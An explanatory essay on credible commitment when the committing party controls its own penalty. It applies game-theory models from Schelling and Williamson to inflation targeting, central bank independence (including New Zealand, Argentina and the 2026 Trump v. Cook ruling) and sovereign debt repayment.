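# Credible commitment when the committing party controls its own penalty

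## When a penalty binds the party that posts it

In economics and game theory, a commitment is a step that a person, company or government takes now to change what it will want to do later. The commitment is credible if the people it is meant to influence have good reason to expect the committer (the party that makes the promise) to follow through. Penalties are a common way to give them that reason. A builder who agrees to pay for every day a job runs late, or a borrower who pledges a house against a loan, is easier to believe because breaking the promise would mean losing the money or the house. This works only if somebody would collect the penalty. Central banks, governments that borrow abroad, mining companies and AI companies have all made promises while keeping some control over the penalty for breaking them, and it is much less clear why anyone should believe those promises.

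Promises need penalties because of time inconsistency, which occurs when the plan that is best for its author on the day of the announcement stops being best once others have relied on it. Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise never to inform on him. Both want the promise to be believable, but a freed prisoner has no reason to keep it, and the kidnapper knows this. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something he could be blackmailed over, or commit such an act in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. The best-known formal model of time inconsistency concerns governments that promise low inflation.

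### Schelling and Williamson on binding oneself

Schelling's main example is a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $19,000 would now cost him $24,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who understands this can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets a better price because he has made paying more than $16,000 worse for himself.

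Schelling saw a flaw in this. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses. Since the third party would collect nothing from that sale, it has good reason to accept the offer. The $5,000 forfeit therefore protects the buyer's position only to the extent that the release is hard to get. Schelling suggested making it harder, for instance by betting with so many people that rounding them all up would be too expensive.

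In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a commitment as a visible and irreversible cut in some of one's own payoffs. To work, the cut has to exceed what the player would gain by breaking his word. In one of Schelling's games that gain is 2. A penalty below 2 would not change the player's later choice, and the opponent can work this out too, so the penalty would only lower the player's own payoff.

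Another American economist, Oliver Williamson, brought the idea from bargaining into the study of contracts. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) separates commitments that support an exchange from threats that serve a rivalry, and treats many ordinary business pledges as "hostages" in the old diplomatic sense. His longer treatment, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), includes a model that shows why a company might want to give a hostage. In the model, a supplier can make a part cheaply if it first buys equipment that is useless for anything else. The buyer places an order, then confirms or cancels it once it knows what the part is worth to it.

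Suppose the part's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the supplier must spend $10 on special equipment and then another $30 to make the part. If canceling is free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even on average. The buyer then cancels whenever the part turns out to be worth less than $50, which is wasteful if it is worth $45 and would cost $30 to make. Now suppose the buyer puts up a pledge worth $10 to both sides, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The break-even price drops to $40, the buyer confirms whenever the part is worth more than $30, and the buyer's average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50. The supplier breaks even in both cases, so the whole benefit of the penalty goes to the buyer, who posted it. A committing party can therefore have a selfish reason to want a penalty that works, at least when it signs.

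### A simple test

Four quantities are enough to compare very different promises. The temptation, *g*, is what the committer gains by breaking the promise when the time comes. The posted penalty, *P*, is the loss it has announced it will suffer if it does so. The escape cost, *k*, is what the committer would lose by avoiding that penalty after breaking the promise. The outside loss, *R*, is the harm others impose whether or not anyone collects the penalty, for example when customers or lenders leave.

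After a breach the committer will pay the penalty or escape it, whichever is cheaper, and it bears the outside loss either way. If outsiders are sure to notice the breach, the promise holds only if

min(*P*, *k*) + *R* > *g*

Suppose a company would gain 10 by breaking its commitment and has posted a penalty of 50, but can get out of the penalty for 3. Its customers would punish the breach with a loss of 4.

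| Case | *P* | *k* | *R* | Cost of breaking the promise | Against *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 3 | 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Fails |
| Penalty ten times larger | 500 | 3 | 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Fails |
| Escape made more expensive | 50 | 20 | 4 | 20 + 4 = 24 | Holds |
| Open escape angers customers | 50 | 3 | 12 | 3 + 12 = 15 | Holds |

Raising the penalty to 500 changes nothing, because the company was never going to pay it. Raising the escape cost to 20 is enough to make the promise hold, even with the original penalty. The last row allows for the possibility that escaping publicly may itself drive people away, so *R* can be larger for a company that escapes the penalty than for one that pays it. If that raises the outside loss from 4 to 12, the promise holds even though the escape cost is still low.

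This is a sketch for comparing cases. Nobody can measure *k* or *R* very precisely, and the committer may misjudge them too, but the sketch does help locate what went wrong in a particular case. In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist Friedman retells a story from twelfth-century England, where King Stephen took John Marshal's second son as a hostage for his father's promise. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen came back, demanded surrender and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had another son, and "the hammer and anvil with which to forge more sons." Stephen could not bring himself to do it. Friedman concludes that the king had overestimated what the hostage was worth to the father, which is a mistake about *P*. But John's escape cost was also close to zero, because Stephen would not carry out the threat. Even a much-loved son would have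 protected the king only if John had believed the threat.

So far the breach is certain to come to light. Often it isn't. Schelling's examples include the employee who agrees not to steal from inventory and the voter who sells a vote in a secret election. Call the chance of detection *q*, and suppose that a breach nobody notices costs the committer nothing. The promise then holds only if

*q* × (min(*P*, *k*) + *R*) > *g*

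In the third row of the table, breaking the promise costs 24, so *q* has to exceed 10/24, or about 42 percent. At a 50 percent chance of detection the expected cost is 12 and the promise holds; at 40 percent it is 9.6 and the promise fails. A bigger fine is a common answer to weak detection, but it helps only if the escape cost is high enough too. If both were 500, a chance of detection just over 2 percent would be enough. If the escape cost stays at 20, a fine of 500 is no better than a fine of 50. A committer who rewrites the rule before acting leaves no breach to detect, so outsiders have to watch for changes to the rule as well as violations of it.

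### Five controls

*The Strategy of Conflict* defines a promise as a commitment that the other party controls and can enforce or release as it chooses. By that definition, a party that can release itself from its commitment has promised little. It can keep that power through five controls, each of which someone else could hold instead.

Writing the rule is the most direct form of control. Schelling imagines an agent whom a board of directors has authorized to pay at most $16,000 for a house, when the board cannot meet again for several months. The seller has to take that limit seriously. If the agent could phone the directors and get a new limit by the afternoon, the seller could treat the $16,000 as an opening bid.

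Judging the breach means deciding whether the committer has broken its word. Schelling mentions that Yale did not let instructors change a course grade once they had recorded it. He presents the rule as protection for the faculty, since nobody gains by threatening a teacher who cannot change the grade. Loose wording can leave the committer to judge itself again. When a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible," outsiders cannot show that it fell short. Schelling advised tying such bargains to something observable, even if the line is arbitrary, such as a fixed loss of inventory that counts as theft.

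A penalty can also bind when someone else holds what the committer would forfeit. A bettor who keeps his own stake can lose, admit that he lost, and still not pay, and the only consequence is a quarrel. Two bettors who do not trust each other can instead give the money to a friend they both trust. The formal version is escrow, in which a third party holds money or property and releases it only when stated conditions are met.

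A committer who has no access to the penalty money may still be able to call off whoever is supposed to take it. Schelling gives the example of a sign on some trucks that reads "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." A robber who reads it knows that frightening the driver will not open the truck. If the cab had an override switch, a robber could frighten the driver into using it.

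Finally, a party may control its own identity. A builder who botches a job can close the firm and open another under a new name, leaving the unpaid damages and bad reviews with the old one. This lowers *R* as well as *k*, since customers cannot punish a firm they do not recognize. Schelling lists the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation for this reason, because nobody would lend to a company, or sign a contract with it, if the law could not reach it. He also gives the example of a contractor with no assets to pay damages, who may lose work he would have done well because he has no way to make his promise credible.

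An outsider can take over only some of these controls. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might make binding agreements with one another, distinguishes an overseer that only verifies commitments from one that also punishes. It suggests that AI systems with unusual preferences about rules might find the verifier easier to accept. In human institutions too, it is usually easier to concede inspection than the power to fine.

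A partial handover raises *k* only if it closes the cheapest route out, because *k* is the cost of the cheapest route still open. Suppose a company could rewrite its rule at a cost of 40, pressure the enforcer for 15, or dissolve itself and start again for 3. Its escape cost is 3. Giving an independent body sole authority over the rule would look like a serious reform but leave the escape cost at 3. That a committer has given up one control is therefore weak evidence that its commitment is credible, unless we also know what it would cost to use the others.

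### The case for leaving the committer some control

Taking all five controls away from every committer would address the worry about escape, but there are good reasons not to do it. The most general one is that circumstances change. Williamson argues that complex contracts are always incomplete because the parties fail to foresee some events and agree in advance on the wrong response to others, having understood their own business less well when they signed. A committer with no freedom to adjust has to carry out the wrong response.

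Outsiders also make mistakes, and some cheat. Williamson's supplier is supposed to keep the pledge only if the buyer cancels, but a supplier that wants the pledge has a motive to provoke a cancellation or claim the pledge on a technicality. This may be very hard to prove in court. One defense is to pledge something that is precious to the giver but useless to the holder. Williamson's example is a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one away as a hostage. He does better to send the less beautiful one, whom his counterpart will be less eager to keep. However, a pledge that is useless to the holder does not compensate the holder if the committer walks away. Giving control to a neutral third party avoids the conflict of interest, although that party may know less about the facts.

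Finally, a rigid promise can force a harmful act, a danger in many of Schelling's tactics. Two bargainers who commit to incompatible positions lock themselves into a stalemate that neither wanted. If a threat of mutual damage fails to deter, the commitment to carry it out serves no purpose and hurts both sides, and Schelling notes that both then have an interest in undoing it. The AI company Anthropic makes a related argument for keeping its safety rules open to revision.

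Part of the tension eases because penalties are finite. The company in the earlier example would lose 24 by breaking its promise, which is enough to outweigh a temptation of 10. If an emergency meant it would lose 100 by keeping the promise, it would break it and accept the penalty, and that may well be the right outcome. A moderate penalty therefore tends to prevent breaches of convenience while allowing those that matter a great deal to the committer. It works poorly when most of the harm falls on other people. A company may also stand to gain 100 from a breach because a competitor is about to overtake it, and the penalty would not prevent that breach any more than it would prevent the one in an emergency.

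The alternative is an escape clause, a term that lets the committer set the promise aside in stated circumstances. But the people the promise is meant to influence can read the clause too, and Schelling warned that visible loopholes reduce credibility. He also warned that a party backing down looks for an excuse, ideally a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side will accept. An honest committer facing a real emergency and a dishonest one facing a mere temptation will both give a reason, and the reasons may sound alike.

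An excused departure differs from an evasion mostly in procedure. A departure is excused when the promise listed the grounds before anyone had an interest in using them, the committer invokes them openly, and somebody else has a say in whether they apply. In an evasion, the committer finds the grounds afterward, or stretches them, and decides for itself whether they apply. Many real cases fall in between, such as when a committer uses a clause it published years ago but is the only judge of whether the conditions are met.

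Williamson quotes a contract that clearly excuses some departures from its original terms, a thirty-two-year agreement on coal deliveries between Nevada Power and Northwest Trading. The parties accepted that the agreement would have defects and that events beyond their control might make it unfair. They gave one concrete marker of hardship, a contract price more than ten percent away from the market price. A party seeking relief has to file a written claim with supporting data. The two then have sixty days to agree on an adjustment, and if they fail, the question goes to arbitration. Either company can get out of ruinous terms, but not on its own word alone. If Nevada Power had decided that the price was unfair and started paying less, its grievance might have been the same, but it alone would have decided whether that grievance was valid.

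## Inflation targets: central banks and the governments that can overrule them

A government that promises low inflation controls nearly everything that could hold it to that promise. It issues the currency, writes the law that governs the central bank and appoints the people who set interest rates. A saver who loses a tenth of the value of her savings to inflation has no arbitrator to go to, unlike the two companies in the coal contract. Economists have proposed several ways to make the promise believable, and most involve giving some control to a central bank that the government created.

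### Why governments inflate more than they want to

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a government that would prefer nobody build on a flood plain and so announces that it will not put up flood defenses. But people can work out that once enough houses stand there, the government will protect them. They build, and the government pays for defenses it did not want. The paper applies the same reasoning to inflation, and Robert Barro and David Gordon's *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983) developed it into what became the standard model.

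In a simple version, workers and firms agree on wages for the coming year, and the raise they settle on depends on the inflation they expect, πᵉ. The government then chooses actual inflation, π. If prices rise faster than people expected, labor becomes cheaper for firms, they hire more, and output rises above its normal level. Inflation also does harm, and each additional point does more than the last. The government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

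*L* = ½π² − λ(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the benefit of a surprise, and λ measures how much the government values each point of it. Suppose λ is 4. Wages are already set by the time the government acts, so πᵉ is fixed. Raising inflation from 3 to 4 percent adds 3.5 to the harm and brings a benefit of 4, so the government does it. Going from 4 to 5 percent would add 4.5 to the harm for the same benefit, so it stops. In general, a small increase in inflation adds harm at a rate of π and benefit at a rate of λ, so the government stops at π = λ.

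| Government's loss when λ = 4 | People expected 0 percent | People expected 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation turns out to be 0 percent | 0 | 16 |
| Inflation turns out to be 4 percent | −8 | 8 |

Workers and firms can do this calculation too, so they expect 4 percent inflation and build it into wages. The government then gets 4 percent inflation with no gain in output, for a loss of 8. If people had believed a promise of zero inflation and the government had kept it, the loss would have been 0. The promise is not credible because a government that people trust can lower its loss to −8 by creating surprise inflation (bottom left cell). Its temptation to break the promise, *g*, is therefore 8.

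The top right cell shows the loss from regaining trust. If people expect 4 percent inflation and the government delivers zero, wages have already risen to match the expected inflation, firms lay off workers, and the loss is 16. In Barro and Gordon's model, the government cannot systematically surprise people once they understand what it wants, but inflation still stays too high.

Reputation might solve this without any new institution. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation*, also from 1983, Barro and Gordon assumed that a government that breaks its word loses credibility for a while. Suppose people expect 4 percent inflation for one year after a broken promise and then trust the government again, and the government gives next year 60 percent of the weight it gives this one. If it breaks a promise of zero inflation, it gains 8 now and loses 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 next year, so it breaks the promise.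 Breaking a promise of 1 percent gains only 4.5, and next year's loss, 0.6 × (8 − 0.5), is also 4.5, which is just enough for the government to keep the promise. Barro and Gordon found more generally that the fear of losing credibility can support some rules, though usually not the ideal one.

Lost credibility is an outside loss (*R*), and its size depends on how long people stay suspicious after a broken promise. If they stayed suspicious for three years, the loss from breaking a promise of zero inflation would be about 9.4, and the promise would hold. Barro and Gordon had to assume how long the suspicion would last, and a real government cannot choose this.

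### A stricter banker, or a charge for inflation

Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and then not interfere. In the example, a banker who minds inflation twice as much as the public weighs a harm of 2π against the same benefit of 4 and stops at 2 percent. People expect 2 percent, and the public's loss falls from 8 to 2. A banker who minds inflation four times as much stops at 1 percent, and the loss falls to 0.5.

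Without economic shocks, the best central banker would be the one most averse to inflation. Rogoff's model includes shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, that raise inflation and lower output at the same time, so its best banker is strict but not absolutely so. The public would accept some extra inflation for a while to save jobs, but a banker who cared only about inflation would not. Rogoff showed that appointing a banker slightly stricter than the public always helps, because it cuts average inflation noticeably while barely worsening the response to shocks. Close to absolute strictness the trade-off reverses, and making the banker stricter still barely cuts average inflation while noticeably worsening the response to shocks.

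Carl Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to avoid the trade-off. The government keeps a banker with ordinary preferences and charges that banker λ for each point of inflation, through pay or the bank's budget. With λ = 4, the banker's loss becomes

½π² − 4(π − πᵉ) + 4π = ½π² + 4πᵉ

The charge exactly cancels the benefit of surprise inflation, and the banker chooses zero inflation. Workers expect this, so the government collects nothing and the public's loss is 0. When an oil shock comes, the banker still responds as the public would want, because the charge is the same for every extra point of inflation. Rogoff's banker, by contrast, resists every rise in inflation more strongly than the public would want, whatever its cause.

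### McCallum's objection

Bennett McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, argued that Walsh's contract only relocates the problem. The government has to collect the charge, and it has as much to gain from surprise inflation as before. Once workers have accepted wages based on zero inflation, the government would like the banker to deliver 4 percent, and it can waive the charge of 16 the banker would owe. Workers can anticipate this when they negotiate.

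How much the contract achieves then depends on the government's escape cost, *k*. If the promise is zero inflation, the government gains 8 by overruling the banker, so the promise holds only if *k* is at least 8. An escape cost of 4.5 supports a promise of 1 percent, and one of 2 supports a promise of 2 percent. With no escape cost and no reputation to lose, inflation returns to 4 percent whatever the contract's terms.

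One reply is that overruling a central bank is slow and public. A central banker can cut interest rates in an afternoon, but amending a law takes months, and workers who watch the legislature debate the amendment will ask for higher wages before it passes. The inflation then comes as less of a surprise, so *g* shrinks, as does the chance of hiding the breach. This reply works well where the government has to change the contract in advance. It is weaker where inflation rises first and the government then quietly declines to punish anyone, which needs no legislation.

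*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) makes the government's power to overrule the central bank part of the design. The government appoints a central banker who is strict on inflation, but it can overrule the banker at a fixed cost. After ordinary shocks, overruling is not worth the cost, so the banker acts freely. After a severe shock, the banker adjusts policy toward the government's preference, but only enough to avoid being overruled. Like a finite penalty, a moderate cost of overruling leaves room to respond to emergencies.

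McCallum's own answer was that the penalty may be unnecessary, because a central banker who understands the model can see that chasing surprises leads to a loss of 8 and refuse to chase them. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, took a similar view in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), having seen little of the supposed temptation among colleagues. Blinder later surveyed central bankers about what makes a central bank credible. They ranked a record of keeping its word first and personal penalties for its leaders near the bottom. Central bankers have an obvious reason to rank penalties on themselves low, but their answer also fits what happened in the country that came closest to trying Walsh's idea.

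### New Zealand's target and the governor nobody fired

New Zealand passed its Reserve Bank Act in 1989, six years before Walsh published the contract. The act made price stability the bank's main goal and put one person, the governor, in charge of reaching it. The finance minister and the governor had to sign and publish a numerical target, and the first one, in 1990, called for inflation between 0 and 2 percent. The government could dismiss the governor for inadequate performance against the target. Ministers could also replace the price stability goal for up to a year at a time, but only by a published order. Officials had considered tying the governor's pay to inflation, which would have been closer to Walsh's charge, but dropped the idea.

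The governor helped write the rule under which the government could fire him. The bank's board watched his performance and advised the minister. A government agency measured consumer prices, but the target allowed for events outside the bank's control, such as changes in sales tax and import prices. The bank itself calculated the "underlying" inflation rate, which excluded these effects, so it produced some of the evidence used to judge its governor.

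Inflation, which had been in double digits for much of the 1980s, fell inside the band by the end of 1991, during a recession that pushed unemployment above 10 percent. The underlying rate went slightly over 2 percent in 1995 and again in 1996. Headline consumer prices had risen more than 4 percent in the year to mid-1995, partly because the index counted mortgage interest, which the bank had raised to fight inflation. The board reviewed the performance of the governor, Don Brash, but did not recommend dismissing him, and the minister kept him. In December 1996, after an election, a new coalition government and Brash signed an agreement that widened the band to 0 to 3 percent.

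The episode resembles what McCallum warned about, in that the bank missed its target, nobody was penalized, and the government loosened the target. But the misses were a few tenths of a point, on a band narrower than the bank could reliably hit. The government changed the rule openly, in a signed document, and inflation averaged about 2 percent over the following decade, so any surprise inflation the government may have wanted was very modest.

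Dismissal was also poorly matched to the size of the miss. Walsh's charge grows with the miss, so an overshoot of 0.3 points costs the banker 0.3λ, while dismissal is all or nothing. Firing an experienced governor over 0.3 points would have hurt the government and might have alarmed lenders more than the overshoot did, so the threat was hard to believe for small misses. It may be hard to believe for larger ones too. In 2022 inflation in New Zealand passed 7 percent, as it did in many countries after the pandemic, and later that year the government reappointed the governor, Adrian Orr, for a second term. No New Zealand government has dismissed a governor for missing the target.

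Evidence from elsewhere also casts doubt on the idea that the target itself lowered inflation. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan (2005) compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the countries that adopted targets, but it had started higher there, and the difference disappeared once Ball and Sheridan controlled for that.

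### Argentina's one-to-one peso

Argentina made a far more rigid promise. Prices there rose more than 2,000 percent in 1990, and the government had little credibility left. In March 1991 Congress passed the Convertibility Law, which fixed the exchange rate and obliged the central bank to hold reserves against the currency it issued. From 1992 one peso bought one dollar. The bank could no longer print money to pay the government's bills, and anyone could test the promise by exchanging pesos for dollars. By 1994 inflation was about 4 percent.

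The law became harder to abandon because people believed it. Banks took deposits and made loans in dollars, including loans to households and firms that earned pesos. Devaluation would ruin many of those borrowers, so the damage from ending the peg grew with each year it lasted. The peg survived a banking panic in 1995, when unemployment went above 18 percent.

Argentina entered a recession in 1998. A 1991 law fixed the peso to the dollar, so the country could not devalue to make its exports cheaper, and wages and prices fell only slowly. In April 2001 the president removed the head of the central bank, Pedro Pou, who had resisted the economy minister's plans to loosen the rules on banks. Later that year Congress passed a law declaring bank deposits untouchable. In December the government limited cash withdrawals, riots followed, and the president resigned. His successor stopped paying the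 country's bonds. On January 6, 2002, Congress repealed the fixed rate, and the government turned dollar deposits into pesos by decree. The peso lost about 70 percent of its value by the middle of the year, and the economy shrank by about 11 percent in 2002.

A very high escape cost kept Argentina's promise alive through one crisis, but the temptation to break it eventually exceeded that cost. Much of the cost fell on depositors, borrowers and people who lost their jobs, and far less on the legislators who voted for repeal. The law did end hyperinflation, and its defenders blame the collapse on government borrowing that the law never limited. Either way, the promise was in a statute that Congress could repeal. New Zealand's looser promise could be adjusted in 1996, and the act that contained it survived.

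### Does independence lower inflation?

The best-known cross-country evidence is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993). They scored the central banks of sixteen rich countries for legal and political independence and compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation. Spain and pre-reform New Zealand, with the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. Alesina and Summers found no comparable link with growth or unemployment, which suggested that independence lowered inflation without harming either.

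This is a correlation among sixteen countries, and something else could cause both central bank independence and low inflation. German voters remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and might have punished inflation whatever the central bank's legal status. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that central banks are independent where a powerful group, chiefly the financial sector, wants low inflation and will defend the bank. If he is right, the law mostly reflects that political support, and a country without it would gain little by copying the law. In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little once they controlled for differences such as openness to trade and past inflation.

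A government can also act contrary to its central bank law. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the rate at which central bank governors lost their jobs was a better guide to inflation, and Argentina had been replacing its governor almost once a year.

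In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) studied inflation after countries reformed their central banks, which is better evidence than comparing countries at a single point in time. Inflation fell most where the constraints on the country's leaders were of middling strength. Leaders under weak constraints could ignore the reform, while policy under strong constraints was already less distorted. This fits the arithmetic of the escape cost fairly well. An independence law raises *k* only if somebody can make the government obey it, and it changes behavior only where *k* was too low before.

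### The power to fire a Federal Reserve governor

The United States has strong constraints on its leaders by most measures, and since 2025 it has been testing whether they cover the central bank. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and by law the president can remove them only "for cause." The Federal Reserve chose its own 2 percent inflation target in 2012, and the law sets no penalty for missing it. Consumer prices rose 9 percent in the year to June 2022, and no governor lost their job over it. Compared with New Zealand, the American system gives up a punishment for high inflation to protect governors from a president who might want higher inflation.

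In August 2025 a housing official appointed by President Donald Trump accused Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Less than half an hour after the accusation appeared online, Trump posted that Cook "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he announced that he had fired her, the first time a president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. Cook denies the accusation and sued, and lower courts kept her in office. She argues that Trump wants to force the central bank to cut borrowing costs. If she is right, he was using the power to dismiss to break the promise of low inflation, whereas New Zealand's parliament intended its dismissal power to enforce that promise.

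On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her case continued. The administration had argued that only the president could judge what counts as cause, and that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook had argued for a short list of grounds, such as neglect of duty, which would have excluded anything she did before taking office. The majority rejected both positions. It held that courts can review the president's reason, which must meet a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on the governor's duties. The president must also explain the evidence and give the governor a chance to respond, and a social media post did not meet these requirements.

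The majority's reasoning resembles Schelling's. Without these limits, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal, and a governor would know this when deciding how to vote. A threat of dismissal can therefore change policy even if the president never carries it out. The Court also allowed judges to keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. Otherwise a president could remove a governor for an absurd reason and benefit from the vacancy for years before the courts ruled the removal illegal.

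The ruling gave the courts the final say on cause but still lets the president act first, and he may try again. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported in October that he had set up a panel to question Cook at the White House. The panel's three members are Trump's top economic adviser, his choice to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and his pick for labor secretary, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook's lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, and she declined to appear. The administration has threatened to go ahead without her and to hold her absence against her. The hearing is set for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*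 (2026), and Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that both sides had asked the judge to pause the lawsuit.

If Trump fires Cook again after the hearing, the courts will have to examine the facts for the first time. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* concludes that the administration would struggle to win that case without new evidence, partly because other mortgage documents reportedly described the property in question as a vacation home. The paper is less confident that Cook would keep her seat while the case was pending. The earlier firing failed because there had been no process at all, and the Court left open how much weight a judge should give a completed process when deciding whether a governor stays in office.

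An administration can also try to influence the Federal Reserve without removing governors. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of the previous chairman, Jerome Powell, in late 2025. It dropped the case in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican senator would not help advance Trump's nominee to succeed Powell while the case was open.

The protection is narrower in law than it may look. On the same day as the Cook decision, the Court voted 6–3 to overturn the precedent that had shielded the heads of other independent agencies (Mueller 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*). *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service 2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far to the new rule that presidents can fire senior executive officials at will. It adds that Congress could define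 cause more precisely or repeal the protection.

The United States has ended a central bank's independence by political means before. Roberts's opinion recounts that Congress voted in 1832 to extend the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, whose directors mostly answered to private shareholders. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, and voters easily reelected him. The next central bank opened only after the panic of 1907 had caused some 130 banks to fail.

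## Sovereign debt: borrowers that cannot be forced to pay

Lenders abroad cannot vote out a government that stops paying them, and for most of history they could not sue it either, because under the doctrine of absolute sovereign immunity a state did not have to answer in another country's courts. According to *The Origins of Argentina’s Litigation and Arbitration Saga, 2002-2016* (Porzecanski, 2016), creditors instead accepted whatever the state offered, refused to lend it more, or asked their own governments to impose trade sanctions and, in extreme cases, to send warships.

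The law changed after the Second World War, as governments and state-owned companies did more business across borders. In 1952 the US State Department adopted the view that a foreign state is immune for its public acts but not for its commercial ones. Congress wrote this into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, and Britain passed a similar law two years later. A state can also waive its immunity, and governments that borrow in New York or London commonly do so in the bond contract.

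A waiver of immunity lets creditors sue a state, but they may still be unable to collect if they win. US law shields a foreign state's property unless the state uses it for commercial activity in the United States, and it gives extra protection to military property and central bank reserves. Most of a state's property is at home, where its own courts decide whether creditors can seize it. Investors had a rare success in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2012), where they were able to claim a New York bank account belonging to an Argentine government agency because the agency had used the money commercially.

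In the terms of the simple test, a defaulting state faces a large posted penalty (*P*), the full legal claim, but a low escape cost (*k*), since it can avoid paying by keeping its assets out of reach. Its incentive to repay therefore comes mostly from the outside loss (*R*). According to a count cited by Porzecanski, banks and institutional investors sued over only 30 of 180 defaults from 1976 to 2010. Lenders kept lending anyway, and economists have tried to explain why.

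### Repaying to keep one's credit

Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz's *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (1981) gave what became the standard explanation of why countries repay. A country whose income varies from year to year wants to borrow in bad years and repay in good ones. No court can make it repay, but if it defaults, nobody will lend to it again. The country therefore compares the money it would save by defaulting with the value of being able to borrow in future bad years. Lenders make the same comparison and never lend more than the country would choose to repay.

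Suppose the country's income alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones, and the interest rate is 10 percent. It borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 22 in the following good year, which leaves it 98 to spend in good years and 100 in bad ones. If it defaulted and could neither borrow nor save afterward, it would spend 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. A country that suffers badly enough from spending only 80 in bad years will prefer to repay.

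Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, found that this reasoning has a gap if a defaulter can still save abroad. Suppose the country is in a good year and owes 22. It defaults and puts 18.2 in a foreign bank at 10 percent. A year later it has 20, the amount it would otherwise have borrowed, so it can still spend 100 in the bad year. It can do the same in every good year after that.

| What the country does | Spending in good years | Spending in bad years |
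|---|---|---|
| Borrows and repays | 98 | 100 |
| Defaults and cannot save | 120 | 80 |
| Defaults and saves abroad | 101.8 | 100 |

The country that defaults and saves never has less to spend than the one that repays, and it has 3.8 more in every good year. The present value of those gains is 22, equal to the debt it defaulted on, so losing access to credit did not reduce its gain from defaulting.

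Lenders might try to get the country to repay by offering a bigger loan next time. If the next loan were more than 24.2, the deposit needed to match it would be more than the 22 the country saves by defaulting. But a loan of 24.2 creates a debt of 26.6, which requires a still bigger loan after that. The debt has to grow by 10 percent a year, and after twenty years it would be 148, more than the country earns in a good year. At some point lenders have to stop raising the amount, and the country will then default. Lenders who foresee this will refuse to make the last loan. Without the prospect of that loan, the country has no reason to repay the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier loan, back to the first.

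A country's actual income is less predictable than this, so a defaulter would also want insurance against bad years. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, also from 1989, Bulow and Rogoff argue that the defaulter could buy it. An insurer paid up front does not need to trust the customer, and only the banks holding the defaulted debt would have a motive to refuse the country. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lending to small countries must rest on what creditors can do to a defaulter directly, for example through the courts or by obstructing its trade.

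### Replies to Bulow and Rogoff

The argument assumes that the defaulter's savings are safe. Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright (2000) pointed out that the foreign bank might break its word too, since a country may find a deposit no easier to enforce than its lenders found the loan. The country's old creditors might also seize the deposit, though immunity law reduces this risk for central bank reserves. In 2011 a US appeals court refused to let Argentina's creditors take about $100 million that its central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

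Another reply is that the argument depends on the interest rate. In the example, lenders could keep the country repaying only by letting its debt grow at the 10 percent interest rate, which is impossible if its income stays flat but possible if its income also grows by 10 percent a year. Christian Hellwig and Guido Lorenzoni (2009) showed that the threat of losing credit can support lending by itself when interest rates are low enough relative to growth. Rates on safe government debt have been below growth rates for long periods, so this could happen in practice, but repayment would then depend on conditions that neither side controls.

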